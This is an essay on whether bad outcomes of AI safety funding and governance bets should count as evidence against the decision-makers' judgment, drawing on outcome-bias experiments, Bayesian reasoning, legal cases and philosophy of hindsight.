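# When bad outcomes count as evidence against the judgment of AI safety decision-makers

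## What is being judged when a bet turns out badly

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of what happens in it follows from a few large decisions about which organisations get money, who sits on a company's board, or which line of research a laboratory pursues. People make these decisions without knowing how they will turn out, and some turn out badly. Suppose a philanthropic funder backs an AI company, hoping to gain a say in how carefully it works. Some years later, the company is racing to build more powerful systems and the funder has little influence over it. Critics conclude that nobody behind the gift should have such money to hand out again. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on how much the outcome of one decision can show about a person's judgment.

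The example resembles a real case. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the grantmaker recommended $30 million for OpenAI, a decision people still argue about. The argument now extends well beyond funders. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo (2026) accuses safety researchers at the leading AI companies of speeding up the technology they meant to make safe. Ngo, who used to work at two of those companies, argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of their stated goals "can't be trusted with great power".

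In this report, the decision-maker is the person or body whose judgment is in doubt, and the judge is whoever assesses that judgment afterwards, knowing the outcome. A funder reviewing its own grants is both. A bet is a decision made under uncertainty that could turn out well or badly. By that definition, nearly everything a funder or laboratory founder does is a bet, including passing up an opportunity.

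### Few people, large sums

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder in the field. According to its September 2026 post *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. A typical grant needs the active approval of one person besides the staff member who investigated it. One $10 million grant went through 12 days after the first conversation. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running survey of who gives what, counts 43 people on Coefficient Giving's AI-focused grant teams, or one for every $20 million or more it expects to commit in 2026.

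No other funder is close to Coefficient Giving in size. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, Jack Lewars (2026) says it is at least ten times larger than almost every other funder. Manifund's figures show a somewhat smaller gap, with $409 million from Coefficient Giving in 2025 and $60 million from Longview Philanthropy, the next largest, and the gap is likely to narrow in 2026. A grantee that loses its main funder often can't find another, and Lewars argues that a single program officer's decision can nearly decide whether an organisation survives. He also points out that a lone funder has no peer to talk it out of a mistake. Lewars runs an advisory business for donors and a fund of his own, and he says readers should discount his case accordingly, but Manifund's figures also show the concentration he describes.

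A foundation that spends a donor's fortune on reducing the risk of catastrophe isn't corrected by losing customers, as a shop is when it misjudges them. Neither the foundation's accounts nor anyone else's show whether the risk went down. Ngo doubts that any existing institution is reliable enough to judge the decision-makers, and leaves the task to individuals, who decide whom to work for, whom to fund and whom to associate with. Those individuals mostly have to rely on the public record of what the decision-makers did, what they said about it at the time, and what happened next.

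### The decision, the person and the picture of the world

Saying that a decision-maker "got it wrong" can mean that this one decision was poor given the information they had. It can also mean that they lack competence, a lasting tendency to make good decisions given the information available. Or it can mean that their world model was wrong, that is, the beliefs about how things work that led to the decision, such as a belief about how soon advanced AI will arrive.

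A decision can be good given the beliefs behind it even if those beliefs are false. Suppose a funder in 2016 believes that human-level AI is at least thirty years off, so she pays to train young researchers who will be at the height of their careers when it matters. She compares programmes, checks their costs and picks the best one. Ten years later, AI has advanced far faster than she expected, and her researchers are only starting out. Her decision was good given her belief, and the disappointing result is a strong reason to think the belief was false, but no reason to think she chose the programme carelessly. Coefficient Giving has publicly revised its views in a similar way. In its 2026 account, it grants that people who took short timelines seriously are "looking increasingly correct", and it now has a team that plans for advanced AI arriving within a few years.

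Whether the false belief counts against her competence depends on the evidence available to her in 2016. If that evidence already pointed towards fast progress and she dismissed it, her belief was a lapse, and someone assessing her may reasonably expect more like it. If the evidence pointed the other way, a competent person would have believed the same thing and lost the same money.

A colleague of hers might show the reverse pattern. He correctly expects fast progress and gives a large sum to a friend's project without reading the budget. The project succeeds. His world model is right, his decision is bad and the outcome is good, so someone who judged only by results would promote him over her. One unread budget isn't enough to judge his competence either, because careful people are sometimes careless.

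The remedy depends on which of these failed. If the bet went badly because of a false belief about timelines, replacing the funder with someone who shares that belief won't fix the problem, and every other bet that rests on it should be reexamined, including bets by people with spotless records.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, make a related point with playing cards. Someone who draws from an ordinary deck, replacing the card each time, learns nothing about the deck from a draw because she already knows its make-up. If she doesn't know the make-up, a single red card is a reason to raise her estimate of how many red cards there are. Suppose she bets on red with the unknown deck and draws black. She should now think less of that deck and switch to another if she can. But the loss doesn't change how good her original choice was, and she may have had no reason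 to avoid that deck when she made it.

### What the decision-maker knew and what the judge knows

A decision can be assessed ex ante, as things stood when it was made, or ex post, as they stand once the outcome is known. A lottery ticket is a poor purchase ex ante, because on average it returns less than it costs, but an excellent one ex post for the one buyer in millions who wins.

Baron and Hershey argue that information which arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the quality of that decision, because nobody could have used it. But they accept that an outcome can be evidence about the decision when the decision-maker knew something the judge does not, which they call Actor Information. Suppose the funder in the opening example received warnings about the company's leadership and kept quiet about them. Companies that attract such warnings presumably disappoint more often than companies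 that do not, so the disappointment makes it somewhat more likely that the funder ignored warnings. When a judge knows only the outcome, Baron and Hershey think it a reasonable first guess that a bad outcome came from a bad decision, and they give space-shuttle accidents as an example. If the judge already knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, the outcome adds no further evidence about the quality of the decision.

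Most cases in AI safety fall somewhere in between. Funders often publish their reasons, but these can be incomplete. For instance, Open Philanthropy's page on the OpenAI grant is a summary that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication.

Judges also make two separate errors, which often occur together. Outcome bias is letting the result change one's rating of a decision more than the information in the result warrants. Hindsight bias is rating an outcome as more foreseeable once one knows that it happened. A judge who says "anyone could have seen it coming" may be making both. Hindsight bias distorts the judge's estimate of the odds, but outcome bias can persist even when the odds are fixed and known to everyone. Baron and Hershey told people the exact probabilities and still got harsher ratings for decisions that had ended badly. Blank, Diedenhofen and Musch, in *Looking back on the London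 Olympics*, also report independent effects of the two biases on how people rate decisions.

### How much an outcome should move a judge

To say that a judge reacted too much, one needs some idea of the right amount. Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, supplies it. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probabilities of two rival hypotheses:

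posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are those the judge accepted before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are those the judge should accept afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. A ratio of 1 means the observation is equally likely under both, so the judge's odds should not change. The further the ratio is from 1, in either direction, the stronger the evidence.

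A weather forecaster says there is a 90% chance that tomorrow will be dry, and it rains. If she is skilled, it rains on 10% of the days for which she makes that forecast. If she is useless and her numbers have no connection with the weather, it rains on those days as often as on any others, say 30% of the time. Rain is then three times as probable if she is useless, so the likelihood ratio is 3. A judge who initially thought she was four times as likely to be skilled as useless had prior odds of 1 to 4 that she was useless. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, so the judge's probability that she is useless rises from 20% to about 43%.

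That is a large change after one rainy day, but it hardly changes what the judge should expect in practice. Before the rain, averaging over the two hypotheses, the judge should have put the chance of rain after the forecaster's next "90% dry" at 14%. Afterwards it is about 19%. Two people could agree on all these numbers and still argue, because one stresses how much the forecaster's reputation has suffered and the other stresses how little reason there is to prepare differently for rain.

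Her forecast also matters. If she had given a 50% chance of rain, the probability of rain would have been 50% if she is skilled and still 30% if she is useless. Dividing the second by the first gives a ratio of 0.6, so the rain would count slightly in her favour. Rain is a bad outcome for a picnic, but it is evidence against the forecaster only if it was less likely assuming she is skilled than assuming she is useless.

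With grants and board seats, there is no long record of past cases, so the judge has to estimate how often a bet of this kind fails when a competent decision-maker takes it and how often it fails when an incompetent one does. The biases distort these estimates. A judge affected by hindsight feels that a competent person would almost never have ended up here, and so sets the competent failure rate too low. Even with correct arithmetic, the ratio of the incompetent rate to the competent rate then comes out much too high.

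### Three positions, and where they part

One view is that a judge should assess only the reasoning at the time. Baron and Hershey quote the decision theorist Ward Edwards, who wrote that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". A second view is that outcomes are imperfect but usable evidence about things the judge cannot observe directly, such as the decision-maker's private information, competence and the soundness of their world model. A third is that outcomes are evidence, but one dramatic failure should change little because a sensible person already expected some failures of that kind. Its best-known recent advocate is Scott Alexander (2024), in *Against learning from dramatic events*. These views overlap. Baron and Hershey accept most of the first and much of the second, and Alexander uses Bayes' rule to argue for the third.

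Much of the disagreement is over the size of the likelihood ratio for a single outcome. The ratio is small when good decision-makers often fail, as they normally do when payoffs are heavy-tailed. A few extreme results then make up most of the total payoff, so a well-run portfolio can consist largely of failures.

How much several failures by the same person add to the evidence from one depends on how independent the bets were. Suppose ten grants all rest on the belief that safety-minded staff can steer an AI company from inside. If that belief is false, all ten will probably fail together, and the judge learns little more than one failure would have shown. In statistical terms, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would carry the same information, is then close to one. Correlated bets are a current concern in AI safety. *Have we already lost?* (2026)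 describes a community that has largely concentrated its investment in one company, Anthropic, which the essay estimates now employs most of the field's talent, weighted by skill.

It can also be unclear whether the outcome was bad at all, and whether the bet caused it. A company can disappoint its backers and still be more careful than it would have been without them, and no one can observe what would have happened if they had stayed away. Even Ngo, a severe critic, says he is not confident that speeding up AI has been bad for the world. His complaint is that people tended to bring about the opposite of what they said they wanted, and he can identify that pattern without judging whether the overall effect was good or bad.

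Judges who agreed on all of this could still disagree about what should follow. Baron and Hershey point out that punishing worse consequences more heavily can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to establish what someone knew and because a simple rule may set a clearer precedent. So one judge might think a grant was well reasoned and still want the grantmaker penalized. Another might come to doubt the grantmaker's competence and want no punishment, only a requirement that a second person approve the next large grant.

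## The view that only the reasoning at the time should be judged

The case for judging only the reasoning comes from decision analysis, a discipline that developed in the 1960s to help organisations choose under uncertainty. *Engineering Good Decisions* (OR/MS Today, 2026) recounts that Ronald Howard, the Stanford professor who named the discipline, was teaching a seminar to General Electric when a participant asked whether the theory could help with a decision about nuclear waste. The results of such a decision may take generations to appear, which is too long for an assessor to wait. Howard thought waiting was a mistake in any case. In Stanford Engineering's *Stanford Professor Ron Howard shares honors for pioneering ‘decision analysis’*, he says nobody can rate a decision by the quality of its outcome.

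A decision can be rated only on how the decision-maker used what she had when she made it. Walls (2016), in *Whats a Good Decision*, lists what she knows (including how uncertain it is), which courses of action are open to her, and what she wants. A good decision follows logically from these. The outcome is not on the list, since she did not know it when she decided.

### A decision as a bet

Baron and Hershey quote Edwards's rule that a judge should look at the stakes and the odds. The rule treats every real decision as a bet, in which the decision-maker chooses which stakes and odds to accept but not the outcome. Suppose two funders have the same information about two similar organisations, and each makes the same grant for the same reasons. One organisation thrives, and the other collapses when its founder falls ill. If outcomes determined the quality of decisions, one funder would have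 decided well and the other badly, even though they did the same thing and no advice given beforehand could have distinguished the two grants.

Peterson's *An Introduction to Decision Theory* distinguishes right decisions from rational ones. A decision is right if its actual outcome is at least as good as every other possible outcome, and rational if the decision-maker does what she has most reason to do at the time. In 1700, King Carl of Sweden led 8,000 men against a Russian army about ten times as large at Narva, with little to gain from winning. A blizzard blinded the Russians, and the Swedes won in under two hours, losing 667 men while the Russians lost about 15,000. Peterson calls the attack right but irrational. The victory depended on the blizzard, so it gives no good reason to try a similar attack in clear weather.

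A rational decision can also end badly. Peterson gives an example using survival figures for heart transplants, simplified so that a patient's genes alone determine how long he lives afterwards. About 71% of patients live for another 14.8 years on average, and two smaller groups live for 3.9 and 2.1 years. The remaining 7.1% die after about 18 days. Without the operation, a patient can expect to live 1.5 years. Weighting each result by its probability gives about 11 years with the operation, so a patient who wants to live longer should have it. About one in fourteen patients who do so will die within weeks, more than a year earlier than they could have expected to die without it. Such a death gives a doctor almost no reason to advise the next patient differently, because the figures already include deaths like it.

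Poker players use "resulting" as a disparaging term for judging a decision by its outcome, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide from the American scientific advisory body. The correct play is the one most likely to win, even if its chance is only 51%, and a player who makes that play every time will still lose 49 hands in 100. If she drops it after a loss, she'll do worse over the evening, and an employer who rewards only winning hands gives her a reason to drop it.

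This view can still be strict. A judge who looks only at the reasoning can condemn a grant even if it succeeds, and can do so before anyone knows the outcome. She can ask which alternatives the funder considered, whether anyone checked the budget, and how likely the funder thought failure was.

The view needs an account of what the decision-maker should have believed. Columbus thought East India lay about 2,300 miles west of Europe, and the true distance is about 12,200. Sailing west made sense given his figure. On Walls's definition, his decision could count as good just because he reasoned consistently from the wrong distance. The National Academies guide sets a stricter standard, which includes an assessment of the situation that "accurately reflects how the world works". Taken literally, that makes outcomes relevant again, since people often discover from later events that their picture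 of the world was inaccurate. A more defensible standard, the one applied to the funder with long timelines, is whether the available evidence supported the belief. Peterson notes that some of Columbus's contemporaries thought the earth was larger. If they had better grounds and he dismissed their view, he reasoned badly, and that would still be true if he had found a short route to Asia.

### The evidence that people overuse outcomes

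Baron and Hershey tested whether laypeople judge decisions separately from their outcomes. In their first experiment, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 medical cases with the relevant probabilities stated. One case concerned a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decided to go ahead with the operation. In one version it succeeded, and in another the man died. The students rated the decision from -3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable). The instructions reminded them to rate the thinking behind the decision.

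The students rated a decision 0.70 higher on average when it succeeded than when the same decision failed. For the physician's choice of a bypass, the mean rating was 0.85 after a success and -0.05 after a failure. Across 140 matched pairs, the students rated the success higher in 44.3%, the failure higher in 9.3%, and the two equally in 46.4%. The equal ratings probably make the students look more even-handed than they were, because each student saw both versions and many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

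Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students in their study whether outcomes should count in judging a decision. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had still rated decisions higher when they turned out well. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, and all four had shown the same bias.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 online participants instead of twenty students, after publicly registering their hypotheses and planned analysis. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could copy an earlier answer. This is also closer to real life, where a judge sees only the outcome that happened. Before rating the decision, participants had to state correctly who had made it, what share of patients die and how the operation had ended. The mean rating was 1.78 after a success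 and 0.68 after a failure. The gap was 0.77 standard deviations when the patient had made the decision and 1.10 when the physician had. The 1988 figures were 0.21 and 0.53, though the change of design makes the two sets hard to compare.

Even after a failure, the average rating was above zero, meaning that people still leaned towards thinking the decision correct, though less firmly than after a success. Everyone heard the outcome before rating the decision, so the experiment can't separate undeserved credit for success from undeserved blame for failure.

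The replication also found far less support for the decision analysts' standard than the 1988 interviews had. Only 44 participants said that outcomes definitely or probably should not count. They still showed the bias, against their own rule, with a gap of 0.64 standard deviations, though the true size is uncertain because the group was so small (the 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 1.08). Most of the other participants were following their own rule when they let outcomes count, so they were mistaken only if the decision analysts are right about what makes a decision good.

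Some participants may have used "bad decision" to mean a decision that ended badly. Baron and Hershey worried about this, so in their fourth experiment they also asked people to predict a physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100, as if patients would use the predictions to choose a doctor. The instructions said that the physician had no information beyond what participants could read and did not perform the operation. Among the 25 people who thought outcomes should play no part in the prediction, a good outcome still raised it by 3.41 points on average. This shift was small, and the two predictions were identical in 62% of the matched pairs.

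### Trust, money and the road not taken

Baron and Hershey's fifth experiment is more relevant to deciding whether a funder should keep control of a budget. In it, 111 students on a decision-making course said whether they would let a classmate choose gambles for them both. The students then read that the classmate had picked once from an ordinary deck of cards and once from a deck of unknown make-up, and had either won both times or lost both times. After two wins, 18 students became more willing to hand over the choice and one became less willing. After two losses, 5 became more willing and 20 became less willing. The other 67 didn't change their minds.

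In half the cases, the classmate started with the unknown deck and then switched to the ordinary one. Switching away from an unknown deck makes more sense after a loss than after a win. The classmate who switched after losing had therefore made a better decision than the one who switched after winning, but the students still trusted the winner more.

People also judge a choice by what would have happened otherwise. In the third experiment, a man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, and he took the $200. Participants rated his decision 15.1 on a scale from -30 to 30 when they learned that the gamble would have lost, and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Similarly, a funder's decision to turn down an AI company will look wiser if the company fails than if it comes to lead the field, even if the funder could not have known which would happen.

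The judges in these experiments had nothing at stake. Brownback and Kuhn (2019), in *Understanding Outcome Bias*, instead had pairs of players play for real money. One player, the principal, won $6 if a six-sided die landed on one of her winning numbers. She began with one number, and the other player, the agent, could buy her up to four more at 50 cents each from his own $13. The principal always saw how many numbers he had bought, and buying them was his only way to help her. She could then punish him by cutting his earnings by up to $4, paying 25 cents for each dollar cut.

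Principals who saw the roll before choosing a punishment took about $1.50 from the agent after a loss and about 50 cents after a win. With the agent's purchases held fixed, bad luck raised the punishment as much as a 1.4 standard deviation drop in his effort. These principals also paid less attention to effort than those who had not seen the roll. Each extra number the agent bought reduced his punishment by 36 cents when the principal had seen the roll and by 57 cents when she had not, though the evidence for that difference is weaker.

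Brownback and Kuhn tried two remedies, and neither worked. The first let principals choose whether to see the roll before they punished. Nearly 90% looked when it was free, and 30% looked when it cost them 25 cents. Few seem to have realised, or minded, that the roll would sway them. The second remedy let people recruited online, who had no stake in the roll, decide the punishment. They gave luck as much weight relative to effort as the principals had.

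Disappointment can't explain the outsiders' reaction, since they hadn't lost anything. Another group of outsiders saw single rounds and earned a dollar if they correctly guessed how many numbers the agent bought on average over the whole game. They could see exactly what he had bought in that round, but they still guessed 0.16 higher when the roll was lucky, so luck had changed what they believed about the agent himself.

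The agents understood this, and when they could choose whether the principal saw the roll before punishing, they revealed 85% of wins and 46% of losses. AI safety organisations and funders make a similar choice when they decide which results to put in an annual report or which grants to write about.

The same pattern appears when people judge those who invest for them. In an experiment at Tilburg, students acting as clients could reward an agent who had divided their money between a safe asset and a risky one. The risky asset had a one in three chance of paying off, and the clients knew both the odds and the amount invested. They gave an average of 29 points out of 100 when the risky asset paid off and 11 when it didn't. Clients who had to set the reward before learning the result gave about 19 in either case. In another experiment, at Heidelberg, clients first told their agents how much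 risk to take. They were more satisfied with agents who didn't follow the instruction and got lucky than with agents who followed it and lost.

### How often a judge knows enough

In all of these experiments, the judge knows everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so any adjustment for the outcome is an error. When the decision-maker has private information, some adjustment is reasonable, and the experiments can't show how much is excessive. Suppose an outsider lowers her rating of a grantmaker from 7 out of 10 to 5 after a grant fails. The failure might justify a drop of half a point or of three points, depending on what the grantmaker knew that she didn't. Baron and Hershey suspect that people overreact in such cases too, but they didn't test this.

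They also concede that some participants may not have believed what the instructions told them about the decision-maker's knowledge. One person who thought outcomes should count wrote that every doctor has some intuition or experience that shapes his decisions. That would be a reasonable assumption about a real doctor. But the bias also appeared in Brownback and Kuhn's game, where participants had less reason to assume extra knowledge because an agent could buy numbers but could not know which way the die would fall.

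AI safety also differs from the experiments because the odds are rarely known to anyone. Peterson distinguishes decisions under risk, where the decision-maker knows the probabilities, from decisions under ignorance, where she doesn't or where no meaningful probabilities exist. Choosing a heart transplant used to be a decision under ignorance and is now a decision under risk. Louis Washkansky, who received the first human heart transplant in 1967, lived for 18 days afterwards. When he agreed to the operation, nobody could put a meaningful number on its chance of success, but he could still decide rationally because he was dying and it could hardly leave him worse off.

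Few AI safety bets are simple to judge. Funding an AI company, for example, can leave the world worse off than doing nothing, so a judge has to consider how likely both harm and benefit seemed at the time. If the funder never wrote down a probability, the judge has to reconstruct one afterwards, when hindsight has already distorted her sense of what was likely.

Insiders come closest to the position of the experiments' participants, so the results apply fairly directly to them. A board member who read the same papers and sat through the same meetings as a colleague may know nearly everything the colleague knew. A funder reviewing its own files may too, if the files are thorough. Outcomes affected participants' judgments even when they believed outcomes shouldn't count, and even when they had no stake in the result. Withholding the outcome until after the judgment prevented this. A funder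 could do something similar by giving old grant memos to reviewers who don't know how the grants turned out. That might work for a small research grant, but it would be hard to find a qualified reviewer who doesn't know what became of OpenAI. For the largest grants, the funder would have to write down its reasoning beforehand and have someone assess it when the money is paid out.

Outsiders have much less access to the reasoning. Board discussions are mostly private, and so are the reference checks, internal objections and rejected alternatives behind a grant. An outsider who tries to judge only the reasoning is therefore judging whatever summary the decision-maker chose to publish. She could wait for the full record before reaching a verdict, but she may have to decide whether to work with the decision-maker long before it becomes available.

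## The view that outcomes are evidence about competence and beliefs

An outsider who can't see the full record of a decision can usually see how it turned out. On the view that outcomes are evidence, knowing the outcome partly makes up for the information she lacks.

Courts have argued over the idea for decades, because they also judge decisions afterwards. *Hindsight Evidence* (Wittlin, 2016) opens with the American case of Sherrod v. Berry. A police officer approached a car whose passenger matched the description of a man who had just robbed a shop. The driver reached into his coat, and the officer, who later described a quick movement as if towards a weapon, shot him dead. When the driver's family sued, a federal appeals court had to decide in 1988 whether the jury should learn that he had been unarmed. Most of the judges said no, because the officer could not have known this when he fired.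 The dissenters thought it could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer.

The dissenters' argument is compatible with judging the officer only on what he knew. The jury had not seen what he saw, and an unarmed man is less likely to move as if drawing a weapon. The fact that the man was unarmed was therefore some evidence about what the officer had seen.

### When the decision-maker knew more than the judge

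Baron and Hershey accept this kind of inference, although they documented outcome bias. *Judgment by outcomes* (Hershey and Baron, 1992) gives the general rule that an outcome is a valid but imperfect sign of a decision's quality whenever the decision-maker has, or ought to have, more information than the judge. Baron and Hershey had already written that outcomes help most when the decision-maker knows much that the judge doesn't, especially if the decision-maker has a motive to mislead the judge about it.

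Because the rule includes the words "ought to have", it also applies to people who never looked for the relevant information. Suppose a grantmaker skips the reference checks, and the grantee's staff later leave because the director bullies them. Although the grantmaker had no private information to suppress, the outcome is some evidence that the director's former colleagues could have warned her, and she was in a position to ask them.

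Baron and Hershey say an outcome gives a judge no information about how much the decision-maker valued the possible results, so a critic couldn't conclude from an AI company's recklessness that its backer cared little about safety. That seems too strong when the critic doesn't know what odds the backer saw. If the recklessness suggests that the backer saw a high risk and went ahead anyway, it also suggests the backer wasn't much troubled by it.

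Hershey and Baron used their rule to criticise other researchers, who they thought had failed to show that judging by outcomes is a bias at all. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also called *Judgment by Outcomes*, accused Hershey and Baron of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of the ordinary fallacy is concluding that it rained because rain makes the street wet and the street is wet, when someone may have hosed it. The probabilistic version would be that bad decisions usually end badly, this decision ended badly, and so it was probably a bad one.

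An example from Wittlin helps show how much of this charge is right. She imagines 200 decisions, half of them good and half bad. Three quarters of the good decisions turn out well, and three quarters of the bad ones turn out badly. Of the 100 bad outcomes, 75 come from bad decisions, so learning of a bad outcome should raise a judge's probability that the decision was bad from 50% to 75%. If 180 of the 200 decisions are good instead, 45 good decisions and 15 bad ones end badly. A bad outcome then raises the probability of a bad decision from 10% to 25%, so the decision was still probably good. Lipshitz is right that a bad outcome alone doesn't show that a decision was probably bad, but it does make a bad decision more likely than it seemed before, which is all that Hershey and Baron's rule requires.

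### Informed then, unforthcoming now

In *Finding Error*, Sanchirico (2003) distinguishes two things that people call hindsight bias. The first is letting an outcome affect your answer when you are asked what you would have predicted without knowing it, which he considers a plain error. The second is using the outcome to judge what somebody else knew. He thinks this is reasonable if the other person may have been in a position to know how likely the event was and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they learned.

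He argues that when a product injures someone, a jury should raise its estimate of how dangerous the product was, just as anyone would think a horse faster after it won a race. The manufacturer designed and tested the product, so its beliefs about the danger were probably related to the real danger. The jury should therefore also raise its estimate of how dangerous the manufacturer thought the product was. This second inference fails if the manufacturer had no way of knowing about the danger. The accident also adds no evidence about the manufacturer's beliefs if the jury can find out exactly what it knew in some other way.

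Both conditions often hold in AI safety, where board members and grantmakers can rarely publish everything they learned.

Sanchirico illustrates the inference with a numerical example involving two urns of 100 balls each. One holds 75 red balls and 25 black, and the other holds the reverse. An experimenter picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball, shows it only to Group 1 and puts it back. Group 1 should be 75% confident that this is the mostly red urn if it saw red, and 25% confident if it saw black. Group 2 knows that Group 1 saw a ball but not which colour, so it should think red and black equally likely.

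The experimenter then draws a second ball in front of everyone, and it is red. Group 2 should now be 75% confident that the urn is mostly red. The probability that Group 1's ball was also red is therefore

0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625

Group 2 has good reason to think that Group 1 probably expected a mostly red urn all along. Sanchirico compares the public draw to a microwave oven blowing up in a customer's flat, and the private draw to what happened in the manufacturer's laboratory.

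The red ball moved Group 2's opinion of the urn from 50% to 75%, but its opinion of what Group 1 had seen only from 50% to 62.5%. The second change is smaller because a single private draw is an unreliable guide to the urn. A funder's private information is likewise an unreliable guide to a company. If events convince a critic that a company was dangerous from the start, the critic should be less confident that its funders had seen signs of the danger than that the danger existed.

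Sanchirico uses his argument to reinterpret a well-known experiment. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) played half an hour of recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth to 76 Stanford undergraduates. Ice and debris could build up under the bridge in winter and make the river flood. Hiring an operator to raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. According to the testimony, the river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never as high as the bridge, and two dock inspectors disagreed about how often boats broke loose in winter.

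Twenty-five students heard the testimony as members of a planning committee, and 6 (24%) voted to hire the operator. The other 51 heard it as jurors. They knew that the city had hired nobody and that the river had flooded in the bridge's first winter, and 29 (57%) held the city responsible. About half of these jurors also heard the judge warn them about hindsight and ask them to imagine how events could have gone differently. These instructions made almost no difference, as 56% of the jurors who heard them blamed the city, compared with 58% of those who didn't.

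Kamin and Rachlinski attribute the gap to hindsight bias. Sanchirico replies that the city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so jurors could reasonably assume that it knew more than they did about what might get stuck underneath. The flood was also evidence about the risk itself. The students' estimates of the yearly risk clustered at 5% and 15%. Suppose a juror would have given the higher figure a 24% chance of being right, and the lower figure 76%, before hearing of the flood. A flood is three times as likely if the higher figure is right, so afterwards she should give it about 49%. This doesn't vindicate the jurors, because the share of students who vote one way isn't the same as one student's confidence, but it shows that a jump of this size need not be an error.

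Some of the gap was probably bias. The jurors were told to estimate the chance of a flood from the information available when the city decided. The flood counts against the city only as far as the city could have known the true risk, so, as with the urns, it is weaker evidence about the city's judgment than about the risk itself. The experiment can't show how much of the gap was bias and how much was reasonable inference. *The skewing effect of outcome evidence* (Pelled, 2023) describes a continuing legal debate between those who warn of hindsight bias and those who defend proper updating.

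More recent experiments suggest that much of this happens through people's estimates of the odds. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants. People who learned of a harmful outcome thought the harm had been more probable than people who learned of a neutral one, and they judged the person responsible more harshly as a result. A judge who doesn't know the odds has good reason to revise their estimate after learning the outcome, though not necessarily by as much as these participants did.

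Sanchirico accepts that people may show bias on top of the reasonable adjustment. He also suggests that, without the bias, they may adjust less than is reasonable, in which case the bias partly corrects the shortfall and removing the bias would make verdicts worse.

### When the judge has read everything

So far, the outcome has helped the judge only because the decision-maker knew something the judge does not. The philosopher Brian Hedden, in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, argues that it can help even a judge who has every document. He disputes the assumption that people are irrational whenever learning that an event happened makes them think the earlier evidence for it was stronger.

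Let A be the decision-maker and H the hypothesis that later proved true, such as "this company will abandon its safety commitments". ES<sub>A</sub>(H) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which A's evidence supported H at the time, and t is some threshold for strong support. P stands for the judge's probabilities. The judge displays hindsight bias if

P(ES<sub>A</sub>(H) > t | H) > P(ES<sub>A</sub>(H) > t)

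In words, she thinks A's evidence is more likely to have strongly supported H if she takes H to be true than if she doesn't. Hedden also gives a version that replaces the threshold with the judge's average estimate of the support, and his argument is the same for both.

One reason for the shift is that the outcome is evidence about what evidence A had. Evidence points towards the truth more often than away from it, or nobody could learn from it. So when H proves true, the evidence the judge hasn't seen is more likely to have pointed towards H. This argument is close to Sanchirico's, but it doesn't require anyone to be hiding evidence. One of Hedden's cases concerns a therapist whose patient admits to violent thoughts and later hurts someone. Even if the therapist is honest, a short written summary can't convey everything she noticed in the room.

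Hedden allows an exception. If a judge learned that a demon had been planting misleading evidence, H's truth should make her less confident that A's evidence supported it. A dishonest grantee could have the same effect. If a company's founders skillfully deceived their backers, the company's later conduct is poor evidence that the backers' files contained warnings.

The other reason applies even if the judge has read the whole file, because she may still be unsure what it supported, and the outcome can help her work that out. Suppose she has raw data on a chemical and a rare cancer and tries to run a regression, a statistical method for estimating how one thing depends on others. She can't remember which of two ways to write one of the formulas. One version gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of getting the cancer, and the other gives 0.001. She thinks the two versions are equally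 likely to be correct, so she is 50% confident that a given exposed person will get the cancer. Then she learns that this person did. Hedden says she should become more confident that 0.999 was the right answer, and by Bayes' rule her odds should go from 1:1 to 999:1.

Judging a grant application is more like this than like the bypass operation with its stated 8% death rate, because someone has to decide how much a referee's worries should count against a strong research record, and no formula settles it. If the company then does what the referee feared, that is some reason to think those worries deserved more weight. Hedden makes a similar point about scientific theories. Someone who isn't sure how much to favor simplicity over fit with the data can learn from which theories turn out to be true.

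He supports this with a fact about probability. If learning one thing makes another more probable, then learning the other makes the first more probable too. Most philosophers agree that if someone discovers that her evidence supports a claim more strongly than she thought, she should become more confident of the claim. So if she learns that the claim is true, she should become more confident that her evidence supported it that strongly.

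A critic can object that a perfectly rational person would never be in this position. Anyone could arguably work out what a body of evidence supports by reasoning alone, and a perfect reasoner would already have done so. On this view, the judge with the regression is only making up for her own defect. Hedden answers that if so, the shift is still the right response to the defect, and that people should hardly be embarrassed that they aren't perfect logicians.

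Hedden also doubts that perfect reasoning would remove the uncertainty. Flawless logic may not settle how to weigh a hypothesis's simplicity against its fit with the evidence. And even someone who reasons flawlessly can have grounds to doubt that she has. Hedden borrows a case from the philosopher David Christensen in which an ideal reasoner proves a theorem, then hears that her coffee contained a drug that causes 99% of people to make subtle logical mistakes without noticing. She is immune, but it would be unreasonable for her to assume so, and therefore to be certain of her theorem. Hedden doesn't claim that this settles the matter, but it doesn't have to be settled for judging funders and board members, because no actual judge is a perfect reasoner.

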